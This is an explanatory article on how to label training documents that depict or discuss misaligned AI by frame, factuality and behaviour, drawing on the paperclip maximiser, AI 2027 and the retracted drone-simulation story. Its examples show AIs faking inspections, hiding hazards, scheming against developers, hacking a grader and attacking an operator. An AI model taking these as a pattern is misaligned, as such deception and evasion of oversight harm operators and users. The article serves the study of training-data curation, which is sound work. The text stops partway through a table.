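# Labelling hypothetical, argumentative and ironic depictions of misaligned AI

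## Texts that discuss misaligned AI without showing it

Some of the text that language models learn from is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims or acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers sort these documents by how they portray AI, because a model may learn to behave as the documents describe. This is fairly easy when a document shows an AI doing something, but harder with essays, thought experiments, forecasts, warnings and satire, which can discuss an AI's misconduct at length without showing an AI doing anything.

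Take one act, an AI lying to its operator, in three invented passages. A newspaper might print this:

> On Tuesday a supervisor at a freight depot asked the scheduling assistant whether the overnight brake inspection had finished. The assistant replied that it had. Its logs show that it skipped the inspection and made up the results.

A short story might run:

> "All quiet below," said the ship's computer, and Ostrowski went back to sleep. The fire had reached the second deck. The computer had worked out that it needed nine more minutes.

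And an essay:

> Suppose an AI lied to its operator about a safety inspection. The operator would see a tidy report and have no reason to look further. Nobody should run a depot based only on a machine's reports.

A depiction is a passage that presents an AI as acting, either in the real world or inside a story. The news report and the story are therefore both depictions, even though the ship's computer never existed. The essay mentions a lie, but only as a hypothetical introduced by the word "suppose", so no AI acts in it and it is not a depiction.

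That word sets the essay's frame, which is the status a text gives to what it describes. A text can report an event as fact, tell it as fiction, suppose it, predict it, argue about it, warn of it or describe it ironically. The news report and the story therefore have frames too, but the term "framed text" covers only texts that suppose, predict, argue about, warn of or ironically describe misaligned AI without presenting it as acting. Of the three passages, only the essay is a framed text. All three would get the same behaviour label, which depends on what the described AI does (here, deceiving) and not on the frame.

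Genre is a poor guide to whether a text depicts misaligned AI or only discusses it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. A textbook chapter that narrates what an AI did is a depiction. One work can also contain both depiction and discussion. *AI 2027* as a whole is a prediction about AI development, but a passage that Tice and colleagues reprint from it is a depiction when read alone. In that passage, an AI called Agent-4 "proceeds as before, but more cautiously this time".

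### What document labels are for

The coder is the person or model that assigns labels. The most obvious use of these labels is to measure how much of a corpus shows AIs deceiving people, how much shows them obeying, and how much only argues about the matter. Tice and colleagues used a cruder tool, a two-stage blocklist that caught general talk about AI and also intelligent non-human characters mentioned with negative sentiment, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the data for the first and longest part of training. The blocklist suited their purpose, which was to remove nearly all discussion of AI and see what changed, but the figure doesn't show how much of the flagged text was story and how much was argument.

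The other use is to decide whether to remove, repeat, mark or rewrite a document before training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did most of this with harmful web text in general. They scored pages from 0 to 5 for risk and used the scores to filter the data. They also had a model rewrite risky pages to add explanation. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynchings were wrong. Finally, they inserted a special tag into potentially unsafe passages so that the model would learn to connect the tag with such content and a search procedure could steer its output away from both.

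Tice and colleagues relied most on upsampling, which means adding or repeating a kind of document so that it makes up more of the training data. They added enough machine-written documents about AI to make up roughly 1% of the total. For practical use, they suggest a possible mixture of upsampling documents about well-behaved AI, putting natural discussion of misalignment into a new context, and filtering selectively.

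Each of these choices goes wrong if the label is wrong. Suppose a developer removes every text labelled "deceives". If the coder gave the freight depot essay only that label, the developer will remove it along with the text about the ship's computer, as well as any other argument for checking an AI's work that was labelled the same way.

### The stages of training

The stage at which a document appears in training also matters, because the stages use very different amounts of text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in general text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. Midtraining is a shorter, later stage that uses selected text. For the K2-Horizon models, it continued the same prediction task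 on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Post-training is the final stage of training and shapes the assistant's behaviour. It mostly uses conversations, tasks and comparisons between better and worse answers. The small models of Tice and colleagues give an idea of the proportions. They were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining, then about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and less preferred answers.

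Essays and stories about AI enter training mainly during pretraining and midtraining, so those are the stages where document labels have an effect. A single essay makes up a larger share of the midtraining data than of the pretraining data. Correcting labels only in the midtraining data is much less work for a developer, but it leaves the pretraining text unchanged.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

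This sorting matters for safety mainly because models might learn how to behave from such text, as well as facts about AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on text about misaligned AI makes a model more likely to behave in misaligned ways. Tice and colleagues take the term from Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout. He set out the idea on 2 March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

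Turner's central argument was that pretraining a capable model on blog posts predicting that advanced AIs will have bad goals makes the model more likely to take on bad goals itself. Turner added that training data might also make a model better at getting around security and monitoring. A label for how a text portrays AI is mostly relevant to the first risk.

Turner's example was a framed text, a blog post arguing that AIs will probably have bad goals. So the hypothesis covered arguments and predictions from the start, as well as stories like killer-robot films.

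Turner's claim is about a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. This is Turner's answer to the objection that a clever model would work out that deception exists even if it never read about deceptive AIs. Similarly, a model trained on more mathematics than code still learns what code is, but tends towards mathematics.

Tice and colleagues propose that the mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which models absorb declarative statements during training and apply them in quite different settings. If the training text repeatedly states that AIs deceive their operators, and a prompt later tells the model that it is an AI assistant in some situation, the model would draw on those statements to predict what an AI assistant would do there. The model's output is its prediction, so it would behave as it expects an AI assistant to behave. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution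 of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a model draws on, before post-training, when a prompt casts it in a particular role.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a related account, based on characters rather than the statements in Tice and colleagues' account. To predict text well, a model must learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in it, including science-fiction robots. The assistant that users talk to is another such character, and post-training adds detail to it without fundamentally changing its nature. On this view, HAL 9000 and the Terminator matter because they are among the characters from which a model can draw its idea of an AI.

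The two accounts are broadly compatible, but they make different texts suspect. "Advanced AIs will deceive their operators" is a general statement, and a model in the role of an AI could apply it directly to itself. The story about the ship's computer makes no general statement but offers a character to imitate. The sentence "suppose an AI lied to its operator" seems to offer neither, since it asserts nothing about what AIs do and the AI in it has almost no personality. Whether models respond to that difference is an empirical question that close reading cannot settle.

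The hypothesis itself is also uncertain. Turner told a journalist it was still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues found an effect in their small models, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that science fiction shaped what Anthropic's Claude models expect of AIs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an influence that fades on tasks unlike the training documents, and AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than anything a model reads before it.

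Even if the hypothesis is right, that does not mean people should stop writing about the risk. Turner makes this point in a notice on the post, arguing that developers should intervene on AI training rather than on human conversation, and that self-censorship would remove too little text to matter among trillions of other tokens. If people keep writing such texts, anyone preparing a corpus has to decide what to do with them.

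### The coder's problem

A warning can be hard to tell apart from the thing it warns of because both contain the same words. The freight depot essay and news report both include an AI, an operator, an inspection and a lie, so a keyword search would return both. But the essay's author wrote it to prevent what the news report describes.

Topic, behaviour and the author's attitude usually go together in ordinary writing, but they don't here. Both texts are about misaligned AI and describe deception, but only the essay takes a side. Attitude is also independent of frame. A novelist may enjoy the cunning of the ship's computer. A philosopher may argue that an AI *ought* to lie to an operator who orders it to help with a murder, and that essay would be just as hypothetical as the one about the depot while approving of the lie. A coder who records one of the labels "against deception" and "hypothetical"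 has therefore not recorded the other.

People who filter harmful web pages ran into a similar problem earlier. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) objected that sorting pages into only safe and toxic labels pages such as medical articles on suicide prevention as toxic. They used three classes: Safe, Topical for pages that discuss a harm, and Toxic for pages that promote it. Topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of the web corpora they examined, compared with 2.1% to 4.1% for Toxic pages. Most of the pages that their classifier wrongly labelled toxic only reported a harmful incident or statement.

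Their distinction between promoting and discussing doesn't quite fit here, though. It would put the news report and the essay in the same category, since neither promotes lying, but the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is not about promotion. A sober news report of an AI that lied still presents an AI as lying, and a model might learn from that, so the report counts as a depiction.

The philosophical distinction between use and mention, that is, between saying something oneself and quoting or discussing it, helps with part of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example of "Jim went to Paris", which uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the word to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024)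 applies the distinction to whole claims. It studies counterspeech, meaning replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to oppose it, and finds that language models often mistook the reply for the claim. This is hard partly because people writing informally online tend to leave out the quotation marks and italics that would signal a mention. Punctuation would not settle every case, because a writer can use and mention the same words at once, as when a sentence borrows someone's phrase in quotation marks and also relies on its meaning.

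The distinction between use and mention helps with an essay that quotes a claim about scheming machines to refute it. It helps less with "suppose an AI lied", where the author quotes nobody and uses "lied" in its ordinary sense, but does not assert that an AI lied. Gligorić and colleagues separate the use-mention distinction from the question of whether a writer is committed to the truth of a statement. A frame has to cover both, so it is a broader concept than mention.

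A coder who recognises a framed text can record it in three ways. The first is to give it the usual behaviour label and a separate frame label that marks it as a supposition, prediction, argument, warning or joke. The second is to give it a reduced weight, a number between 0 and 1, so that it counts for less than a depiction. The third is to give it the same label as a depiction and record nothing about the frame.

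## How to decide which frame a text has

Before choosing one of these three records, the coder has to work out which frame the text has. Two careful readers can easily disagree about this, often because one is thinking about whether the AI's act happened and the other about what the author wants. It helps to take the questions separately and in the same order every time:

1. Choose the unit to label, either a passage or a whole document.
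2. Ask whether the unit presents an AI as acting.
3. Ask whether the author says that the act happened, tells it as part of a story, supposes it or predicts it.
4. Ask whether the author is asserting something, arguing, warning or quoting someone else.
5. Assign the behaviour label separately.

For the freight depot essay, the unit is the whole text, which doesn't present any AI as acting. The author supposes a lie and uses it to warn people who run depots, so the frame label is "supposed, warning" and the behaviour label is "deceives". If a codebook (the coder's written instructions) allows only one word for the frame, "supposed" is better because the coder can point to the word "suppose" in the text, while an author's purpose is more open to interpretation. Some texts, such as an essay on why machines might want power, describe no particular act, so their frame depends only on what the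 author is doing.

### A passage or a whole document

Labelling whole documents takes little work, and researchers often do it. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses about a million web documents, each with a single format label such as "News Article" or "Creative Writing". *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of news stories, uses a model to label each article's portrayal of AI with one word (positive, negative or neutral).

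A writer can give events different statuses within one document, or even one sentence. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, treat status as a property of events rather than sentences. One of their examples describes future primaries "where crossover voting is barred" and in which Bush "may well have an easier time". The writer presents the ban as a fact and the easier time as a possibility, and leaves open whether anyone will cross over despite the ban. A similar sentence about an AI might be "The assistant, which faked Monday's inspection, might fake Friday's too."

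Labelling every event in a pretraining corpus would be very expensive. Labelling each passage is a reasonable compromise, if a passage is a stretch of text in which the answers about the act and the author stay the same. A new passage starts where one of those answers changes for more than a sentence or so. Many web documents will contain only a few passages because they are short. The median document in the *IdeaLens* training set is 823 words long, even though *IdeaLens* keeps only documents of at least 500 words.

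### Whether an AI acts

The coder should find the clauses in which an AI does something, then look elsewhere in the unit for words that show the author isn't presenting the act as happening, such as "if", "might", "will" or "the idea that". If there are none, the passage is a depiction.

These words can have a long reach, as in this invented passage:

> Suppose an AI ran a dam. One night it notices a crack in the wall. It tells nobody, because the engineers would drain the reservoir.

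The last two sentences would be a depiction if they stood alone, but here "suppose" applies to them and to what follows until the author draws a conclusion or changes the subject. A supposition can also become a story. If the author gives the dam's AI a name, has it chat with the engineers for two pages and never uses the case to support a point, the coder should treat the passage as fiction. No rule will settle exactly where a supposition becomes fiction, so a codebook should include borderline examples of both.

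A general claim such as "AIs deceive people" is not a depiction, even in the present tense, because no particular AI does anything in it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a narrower standard to one set of machine-written training documents. These had to show an assistant's own outputs word for word, which ruled out case studies, later reports and stories that only summarise what the AI did. The newspaper report about the freight depot would not meet that standard, but it is still a depiction in the sense used here. A developer who suspects that verbatim outputs affect models more strongly could ask coders to record them as an extra detail.

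### Whether it happened, and how sure the author is

Linguists use the term "factuality" for whether a writer or speaker presents an event as a fact, a possibility or something that did not happen (Saurí and Pustejovsky). Factuality doesn't depend on whether the event really happened, so a coder labelling a news report about a lying AI doesn't need to find out whether the AI lied.

Their scale combines how certain someone is about an event with whether they affirm or deny it. The example sentences here are invented:

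| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CT+ | Certain | The assistant faked the results. |
| PR+ | Probable | The assistant probably faked the results. |
| PS+ | Possible | The assistant may have faked the results. |
| CT− | Certainly not | The assistant did not fake the results. |
| PR− | Probably not | The assistant probably did not fake the results. |
| PS− | Possibly not | The assistant may not have faked the results. |
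| CTu | Certain, but the sentence leaves out which way | The auditor knows whether the assistant faked the results. (the auditor's view) |
| Uu | Unknown or uncommitted | The auditor does not know whether the assistant faked the results. (the auditor's view) |

A codebook can borrow this scale, but some of the vocabulary is misleading. Saurí and Pustejovsky list "suppose" as a verb of belief, as in "she supposes the train is late", and score the event as probable for the person who supposes it. Someone who writes "suppose an AI lied" expresses no belief, so Uu fits better. Saurí and Pustejovsky also use "counterfact" for any event that a writer denies, such as the lie in "the AI did not lie". A coder should distinguish this from an ordinary counterfactual, such as "had the AI lied, the bridge would have fallen", because "the AI did not lie" is a plain report about an honest AI.

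A coder also has to look beyond the nearest hedge. In one of their examples, Koenig denies that Freidin "may have left the country", and in another, Koenig suspects it. Both contain "may", but Koenig considers the departure certainly false in the first and possible in the second. Similarly, "the company denies that its model may have lied" is a denial, despite the "may".

*A New Dataset and Evaluation for Belief/Factuality* (Prabhakaran, By and colleagues, 2015) uses a simpler scheme with four classes. The writer can firmly believe a statement, believe it without being certain, report somebody else's belief, or express no belief, as in a question or a wish. *Committed belief annotation and tagging* (Diab, Levin and colleagues, 2009) had no separate class for reported belief. Prabhakaran and colleagues merged "possible" and "probable" because the difference is hard to label and perhaps not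 very valuable. A frame codebook can do the same, since neither "it might lie" nor "it will probably lie" presents an AI as lying.

Of the 143,240 statements from online forums in one training set, 56% were labelled as firm beliefs, 3% as uncertain beliefs, 5% as reported beliefs and 36% as expressing no belief. The last class is too broad for coding frames because it would group "suppose an AI lied" with "did the AI lie?" and "I hope the AI lied".

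The schemes also differ in how they label statements about the future. Prabhakaran and colleagues would count "An AI will deceive its operators by 2030" as a firm belief, like their own example, "The sun will rise tomorrow". *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a dataset with five values, uses the same value for events that are certain to happen and events that certainly have happened. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) has language models label future events "unknown" unless the text indicates a probability. The Facta task at EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology, records time separately from certainty, as past or present, future, or unspecified. Facta's approach is the one to borrow, because without a separate record of time, a confident forecast looks the same as a report of something that has happened.

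None of these schemes has a value for fiction. A novelist can write "the computer lied" with as much certainty as a reporter, and a coder who takes the sentence at face value will give both the same score. To tell them apart, the coder has to consider where the text appeared, how the author tells it and how plausible the events are. *Did It Happen?* found that context and world knowledge matter even in ordinary news text, where the wording alone doesn't settle whether an event happened.

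### Who is speaking

If a reporter writes that a company *knew* its model had lied, the reporter also accepts that the model lied. If the company *said* so, the reporter takes no position, and if the company *pretended* so, the reporter rejects it. Saurí and Pustejovsky give each case two values, one for the writer and one for the person the sentence is about. Some sentences need more values. In one of their examples, Nelles says that Germany has been pretending nuclear power is safe. The claim that nuclear power is safe is true according to Germany and false according to Nelles, and the writer takes no position.

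In the researchers' model, a full record of an event lists who judged it, when, and what value they assigned. The researchers left time out of their software, but a frame codebook needs it because people sometimes change their account of what an AI did.

When a writer quotes a claim without taking a position, the coder should record "quoted" along with the frame of the quoted words. "The minister said that the chatbot lied" is a quoted report, and "the minister said that chatbots will lie" is a quoted prediction. Coders can easily forget the speaker, and Prabhakaran's annotators sometimes labelled reported beliefs as the writer's own. As a precaution, coders can mark the word that introduces a new speaker, such as "say", and link it to that speaker, as annotators do in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025).

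Linguistic work helps less with arguments and warnings. Prabhakaran and colleagues record no attitude except belief, and they set aside irony, which needs its own rules. The codebook therefore has to define these frames itself.

### Keeping behaviour separate

The behaviour label comes last so that the frame does not influence it. If a text denies that an AI misbehaved, the behaviour label still names the misbehaviour, and the frame label should record the denial. For example, "The story that an AI lied is false" is labelled "deceives" because it is about a lying AI, even though that AI never existed. By contrast, "The AI considered lying and then told the truth" describes an honest AI.

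### Six frames and their near misses

All the examples here are invented. Each near miss resembles the frame but belongs elsewhere.

| Frame | Definition | Typical wording | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | The author supposes a case in order to draw a conclusion from it. | "suppose", "imagine", "one can conceive of" | "Imagine a heating AI that locks the doors to save warmth. Nothing in its goal would stop it." | "Imagine my surprise when the heating AI locked the doors." This reports a real act. |
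| Counterfactual | The author says what would have followed from something that did not happen. | "had it", "would have" | "Had the trading system hidden its losses, the bank would have failed by Friday." | "If the trading system hid its losses, the auditors will find out." It may have hidden them, so this is an ordinary supposition. |
| Forecast scenario | The author sets out a course of events as a prediction, often in dated steps. | "by 2031", "we expect", the present tense under a future date | "2031: the grid's AI starts under-reporting demand. We think this is more likely than not." | A novel set in 2031 whose author predicts nothing. This is a story. |
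| Argument | The author gives reasons for or against a claim about AI. | "because", "it follows that", "critics object" | "An AI that wants to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off." | "The AI blocked the off switch because it wanted to finish its task." This explains an act that the author reports. |
| Warning | The author describes a possible harm so that people will prevent or avoid it. | "must not", "beware", "before it is too late" | "Never let the pharmacy AI approve its own orders. It could hide its mistakes." | "After the pharmacy AI hid its mistakes, regulators warned hospitals." This reports both the act and the warning. |
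| Report of a laboratory test | Researchers describe what a real model did in a situation they set up. | "in our test", "in 12 of 100 runs" | "In 12 of 100 runs, the model told the manager that the backup had finished. It had never started it." | "We will tell the model that the backup failed and see whether it lies." Nobody has run this test yet. |

The table includes the laboratory report because coders are likely to mistake it for a hypothetical. The manager and the backup may be made up, but the model really did produce the false statement, so the report is a depiction and not a framed text. Its frame label is "reported as fact", with a note that the act took place in a test.

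### Bostrom's paperclip maximiser

The best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI began as two short passages in a philosophy paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom writes that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. He says it "seems perfectly possible" for one to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and that it would resist any attempt to change this goal.

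In this passage, Bostrom supposes an AI and uses it in an argument about motives, but no AI acts. With the passage as the unit, the frame label is "supposed, argument" and the behaviour label is "resists changes to its goals".

In the second passage, later in the paper, Bostrom says that if programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system, it "could result" in a paperclip-making superintelligence that "starts transforming first all of earth" and then parts of space into paperclip factories. "Starts" is in the present tense, but "could result" marks the event as supposed. Bostrom ends the paragraph by telling readers to be careful what they wish for. This passage is "supposed, warning" and its behaviour label is "seizes resources". If the coder labels the whole paper, the paper's frame is argument.

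Later versions of the same idea can get different labels. In another paper, Bostrom writes that "one can easily conceive of" an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to maximise paperclips. This is still a supposition, but it gets no behaviour label because the sentence mentions a goal and no act.

Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* introduces a runaway AI with the word "imagine" and then narrates in the present tense. The AI devotes all its energy to getting paperclips, and eventually it "starts transforming" the Earth. The writer quotes "starts transforming" from Bostrom but leaves out "could result", so only the word "imagine" makes the passage a thought experiment. A coder who received only the sentences after that word would call them a depiction.

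*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) opens by attributing to Bostrom the statement that "our demise may come at the hands of a superintelligence" that wants more paperclips. This passage is a quoted warning about the future, and it leaves out Bostrom's condition that programmers make a mistake. Chen then explains that Bostrom invented the case to expose flaws in how people think about superintelligence, and that explanation has a different frame.

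### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a harder case because it is a forecast written as a story. On its website, *AI 2027* describes its scenario as a "best guess" and its goal as "predictive accuracy". The website also explains that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material in an engaging style. In the story, "Agent-4, like all its predecessors, is misaligned". The AI then plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and researchers catch it.

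A newspaper column, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), calls AI 2027 a "detailed fictional scenario". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, called it a "scenario forecast" in a podcast interview with Lawfare, adding that it was one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to the authors. The coder should use Kokotajlo's description, because the authors, unlike a novelist, are making claims about the real future. They invented a company, OpenBrain, only to avoid singling out a real one.

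The preface frames everything after it, so the whole document is a forecast scenario. The passages about Agent-4, which are depictions when read alone, get the behaviour label "deceives" or "schemes against its developers".

In boxes set into its story, AI 2027 argues about which goals training might produce, describes its account of Agent-4's psychology as speculation, and mentions real tests. One box refers to OpenAI researchers who found that a model was hacking the system that graded it and had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. A coder who marks every sentence between the preface and the ending as a forecast will miss this report of a real event.

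The two endings also differ in that the "race" ending is based on what seemed most plausible to its authors, and the "slowdown" ending on what they thought would most likely keep humans in control instead. The slowdown ending is closer to a supposition because it describes what would follow from a different choice.

A forecast can also look like history once its dates have passed. The first chapter covers mid-2025, when "the world sees its first glimpse of AI agents". To someone reading in late 2026, this looks like a report of recent events. It is still a forecast, whether or not it came true, because it was published as a prediction in April 2025.

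### The rogue drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes at length from the summary of the talks that the society posted. According to the summary, an AI-enabled drone in "one simulated test" attacked its human operator because it scored points for destroying missile sites and the operator sometimes refused to let it. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

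The story spread quickly. On 1 June, 98.7 The River's *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023) said that "the drone attacked the operator" and called this an "incident". DP Tribune's headline, *US military AI drone simulation kills operator*, kept the word "simulation", though a hurried reader could still think a real person had died. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet whose text omitted the word and stated that the AI "started attacking the human operators".

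On 2 June the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, though he still considered it "a plausible outcome". Air Force Times reported that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

| Text | Presents an AI as acting? | Status of the act | What the writer is doing |
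|---|---|---|---|
| Original blog post | Yes | Happened, in a test | Quoting Hamilton |
| 98.7 The River | Yes | Happened | Asserting |
| Tweet reproduced by Full Fact | Yes | Happened | Asserting |
| Hamilton's correction | No | Supposed, and denied as an event | Arguing that it is plausible |
| Opening of the Air Force Times article | No | Supposed, and denied as an event | Quoting the Air Force |

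The blog post's writer introduces the account with "he notes that", which is closer to "he knows that" than to "he said that", so the writer seems to have believed it. The post's frame is therefore "reported as fact", with a note that the act took place in a test. Every row has the same behaviour label, "attacks its overseer and blocks oversight". A one-word answer of the kind used in *The Many Morals of AI* would not distinguish the rows either, since it would probably be "negative" for both the original story and the correction.

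Coders should not relabel the blog post as a thought experiment, even though Hamilton has corrected it, because a model that trains on the original post is still training on an account that presents the test as real. Coders also don't have to settle what happened. Full Fact found no evidence that the events had occurred as first described, but could not verify which simulations the Air Force had or had not run. Coders need only add that the speaker withdrew the account on 2 June, which they can do using the date in Saurí and Pustejovsky's full record.

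### Documents with more than one frame

Suppose a 1,000-word essay argues that AI should not run waterworks unsupervised. It opens with 200 words of argument. A 350-word story follows, set off by asterisks, in which a control system called Marlow hides a leak from the night engineer. The essay then returns to its argument for 350 words and ends with a 100-word warning to city councils.

The coder can label each passage and add up the words, or give the whole essay the frame that takes up the most words:

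| Rule | Depiction | Argument | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label passages and add them up | 350 words | 550 words | 100 words |
| Label by the dominant frame | 0 words | 1,000 words | 0 words |

In a corpus of 10,000 such essays, coders who label passages would count 3.5 million words of depiction, while coders who label each essay by its dominant frame would count none. Labelling by the dominant frame can also overcount depiction. If the story were 600 words long and the argument 300, the dominant frame would be fiction, and coders would count all 1,000 words as depiction.

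Counting passages instead of words gives yet another figure. The only depiction in the original essay is a story that makes up one of its four passages (25%) but 35% of its words. A codebook should specify counting by words, because a language model trains on every word and a long story contributes more than a short one.

"Dominant" also needs a definition, because an article's headline can have a different frame from most of its text. The War Zone updated its drone article and changed the headline to say that the drone was a "thought experiment", but by word count, most of the article still discusses a test that the writer treats as real. The opening paragraph introduces "a simulated test", and further down the writer comments that "it's not immediately clear when this test occurred". Similarly, but on a smaller scale, an Air Force Times article opens with a denial and later retells the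 drone's attack in sentences that would be a depiction by themselves.

Labelling passages is the better rule where the budget allows it, because a coder can work out the dominant frame from passage labels but can't recover the passage labels from a single document label. It takes more work, since the waterworks essay needs four decisions instead of one. The two rules give the same result for short documents with a single frame, so a coder can save time by marking passages only in long or visibly mixed documents.

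### Frames that go missing before training

Sometimes only a title, preface, footnote or image shows a text's frame, and software that extracts text from web pages may drop it. A text-only copy of the tweet about the drone would omit the attached screenshot, which mentioned a simulation. Willison (2023) quoted the original drone account on a blog and later added a bracketed update calling it a thought experiment. If a cleaning step removes bracketed text, only the account of the test remains.

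The PDF edition of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates in its main text that AI agents "struggle to get widespread usage". The footnote to that sentence begins "Specifically, we forecast" and gives a predicted benchmark score. An extraction that keeps only the main text loses the forecast and reads like a report.

Training software cuts long documents into pieces, so even a preface that survives extraction may be separated from the passage it covers. Tice and colleagues used a window of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, in pretraining and extended it to 16,384 in midtraining. The preface of *AI 2027* comes many thousands of words before Agent-4 appears, so the shorter window could not hold both.

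The coder should therefore label the text as the model will receive it, after extraction and cutting, and then check the original page. If the original has a frame that the training text lacks, the coder should record both labels. The Agent-4 passage would be labelled "forecast in the source, depiction in the training text".

The developer can then decide whether to repair the text. A short line such as "From a forecast published in April 2025" at the start of each piece would replace a lost preface, and footnotes can go in brackets after the sentences they belong to. After any repair, the coder has to label the passage again, since the text the model will read has changed.

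## How to code irony and satire

A supposition or a forecast usually leaves some trace in the text, such as "suppose" or "by 2031". Irony often leaves none. Take this invented remark about the freight depot:

> The assistant told us again that the brakes were fine. Such an honest machine.

The remark describes an AI telling the truth if the author means it, and an AI lying if the author is being ironic. A coder who goes by the wording alone can therefore get both the frame and the behaviour wrong. With the other frames, a coder who misjudges the frame will usually still get the behaviour right.

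### What an ironic author is doing

A coder can't handle irony just by finding the ironic sentences and reversing them. That would work if the older account of irony were complete. In that account, the speaker says one thing and means the opposite, so "It's lovely weather", said in a downpour, means that the weather is awful.

Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to show distance from it. The thought may be something another person said or might think, or a common hope or expectation. In an example from their *Irony and relevance* (1998), a friend promises to be ready "at five at the latest". The reply "You mean at five tomorrow?" echoes what the friend might really be thinking, while "You're so punctual!" echoes the general expectation that people turn up on time.

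Taking an ironic statement to mean the opposite of what it says is often wrong. A mother looks at a messy bedroom and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, so she doesn't mean the opposite. According to Sperber and Wilson, she is distancing herself from the idea that this remark would be relevant to the room in front of her.

Their account also explains why ironic praise is more common than ironic blame. Anyone can echo the hope that things will go well, but ironic blame only works if somebody expected or wanted things to go badly. Saying "John was certainly knocked out early" of a tennis player who reached the semi-final doesn't work as irony unless somebody had predicted or hoped for an early exit. "Well, the robots certainly finished us off by Christmas" works as a joke because some people do predict such things, and those people are its target.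 A coder can often find the target of a joke by asking whose thought the author is echoing.

Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, compares the echo account with a rival one, in which the speaker pretends to say something sincerely and expects the audience to see through the pretence. Garmendia (2018), in *Irony as Echo*, considers the echo account a strong alternative to the idea that ironic speakers mean the opposite of what they say, but finds shortcomings in it. Coders don't have to settle the dispute. The echo account is easier to apply to a one-line remark and the pretence account to a long parody, but both require coders to distinguish the words from the author's own view.

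Irony differs from a hoax partly because the author means the audience to see through the words. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's search assistant told users that two US politicians had died of rabies. Reddit users had made the story up, and DuckDuckGo said its assistant had been "deliberately tricked", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). If an author wants a reader or a machine to believe a false report, the frame label should be "reported as fact", with a note that the report is a hoax.

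### Four kinds of joke about AI

These examples are all invented. The first is satire of an AI company:

> Brightloom announced on Monday that its next assistant will lie to customers up to 40% more warmly. "We heard your feedback," said the chief executive.

The passage shows a company boasting about a product. No AI acts in it, because the assistant hasn't come out yet. If the article also said that the assistant had lied to a reporter at the launch, that part would be a depiction. Satirical news often includes details like that, so a coder can't assume that satire never depicts AI.

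Other satire makes fun of people who fear AI:

> Local man Desmond Hale now sleeps in the garden, after his smart speaker went "suspiciously quiet" during a programme about knives.

The speaker only stays quiet here. Hale thinks it is plotting, and the author finds this ridiculous. The behaviour label still names the plotting, just as it names the misbehaviour in a text that denies an AI misbehaved.

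Then there is the joke that pretends to welcome AI rule:

> Wonderful news that the machines will be in charge by spring. They can hardly do worse than the council.

Reversing the first sentence would give "terrible news that the machines will be in charge", but the author probably doesn't expect them to be in charge. The second sentence may be sincere. The target could be the council, AI enthusiasts, or both, and the coder should be free to record more than one.

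A parody in an AI's own voice is different:

> Hi there! I've cancelled your dentist, because you won't be needing teeth. I've also told your wife that this was your idea. Was this answer helpful?

The passage is ironic, but it also counts as a depiction because the AI overrides its user and lies. The author is mocking over-friendly assistants and perhaps the companies that make them. The coder should also note that the AI speaks in the first person. It talks very much like the assistant a developer is trying to train, which matters if models learn how an assistant behaves partly from characters in their training data, as in Anthropic's persona account.

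| Joke | Depiction? | Frame label | Behaviour label | Target |
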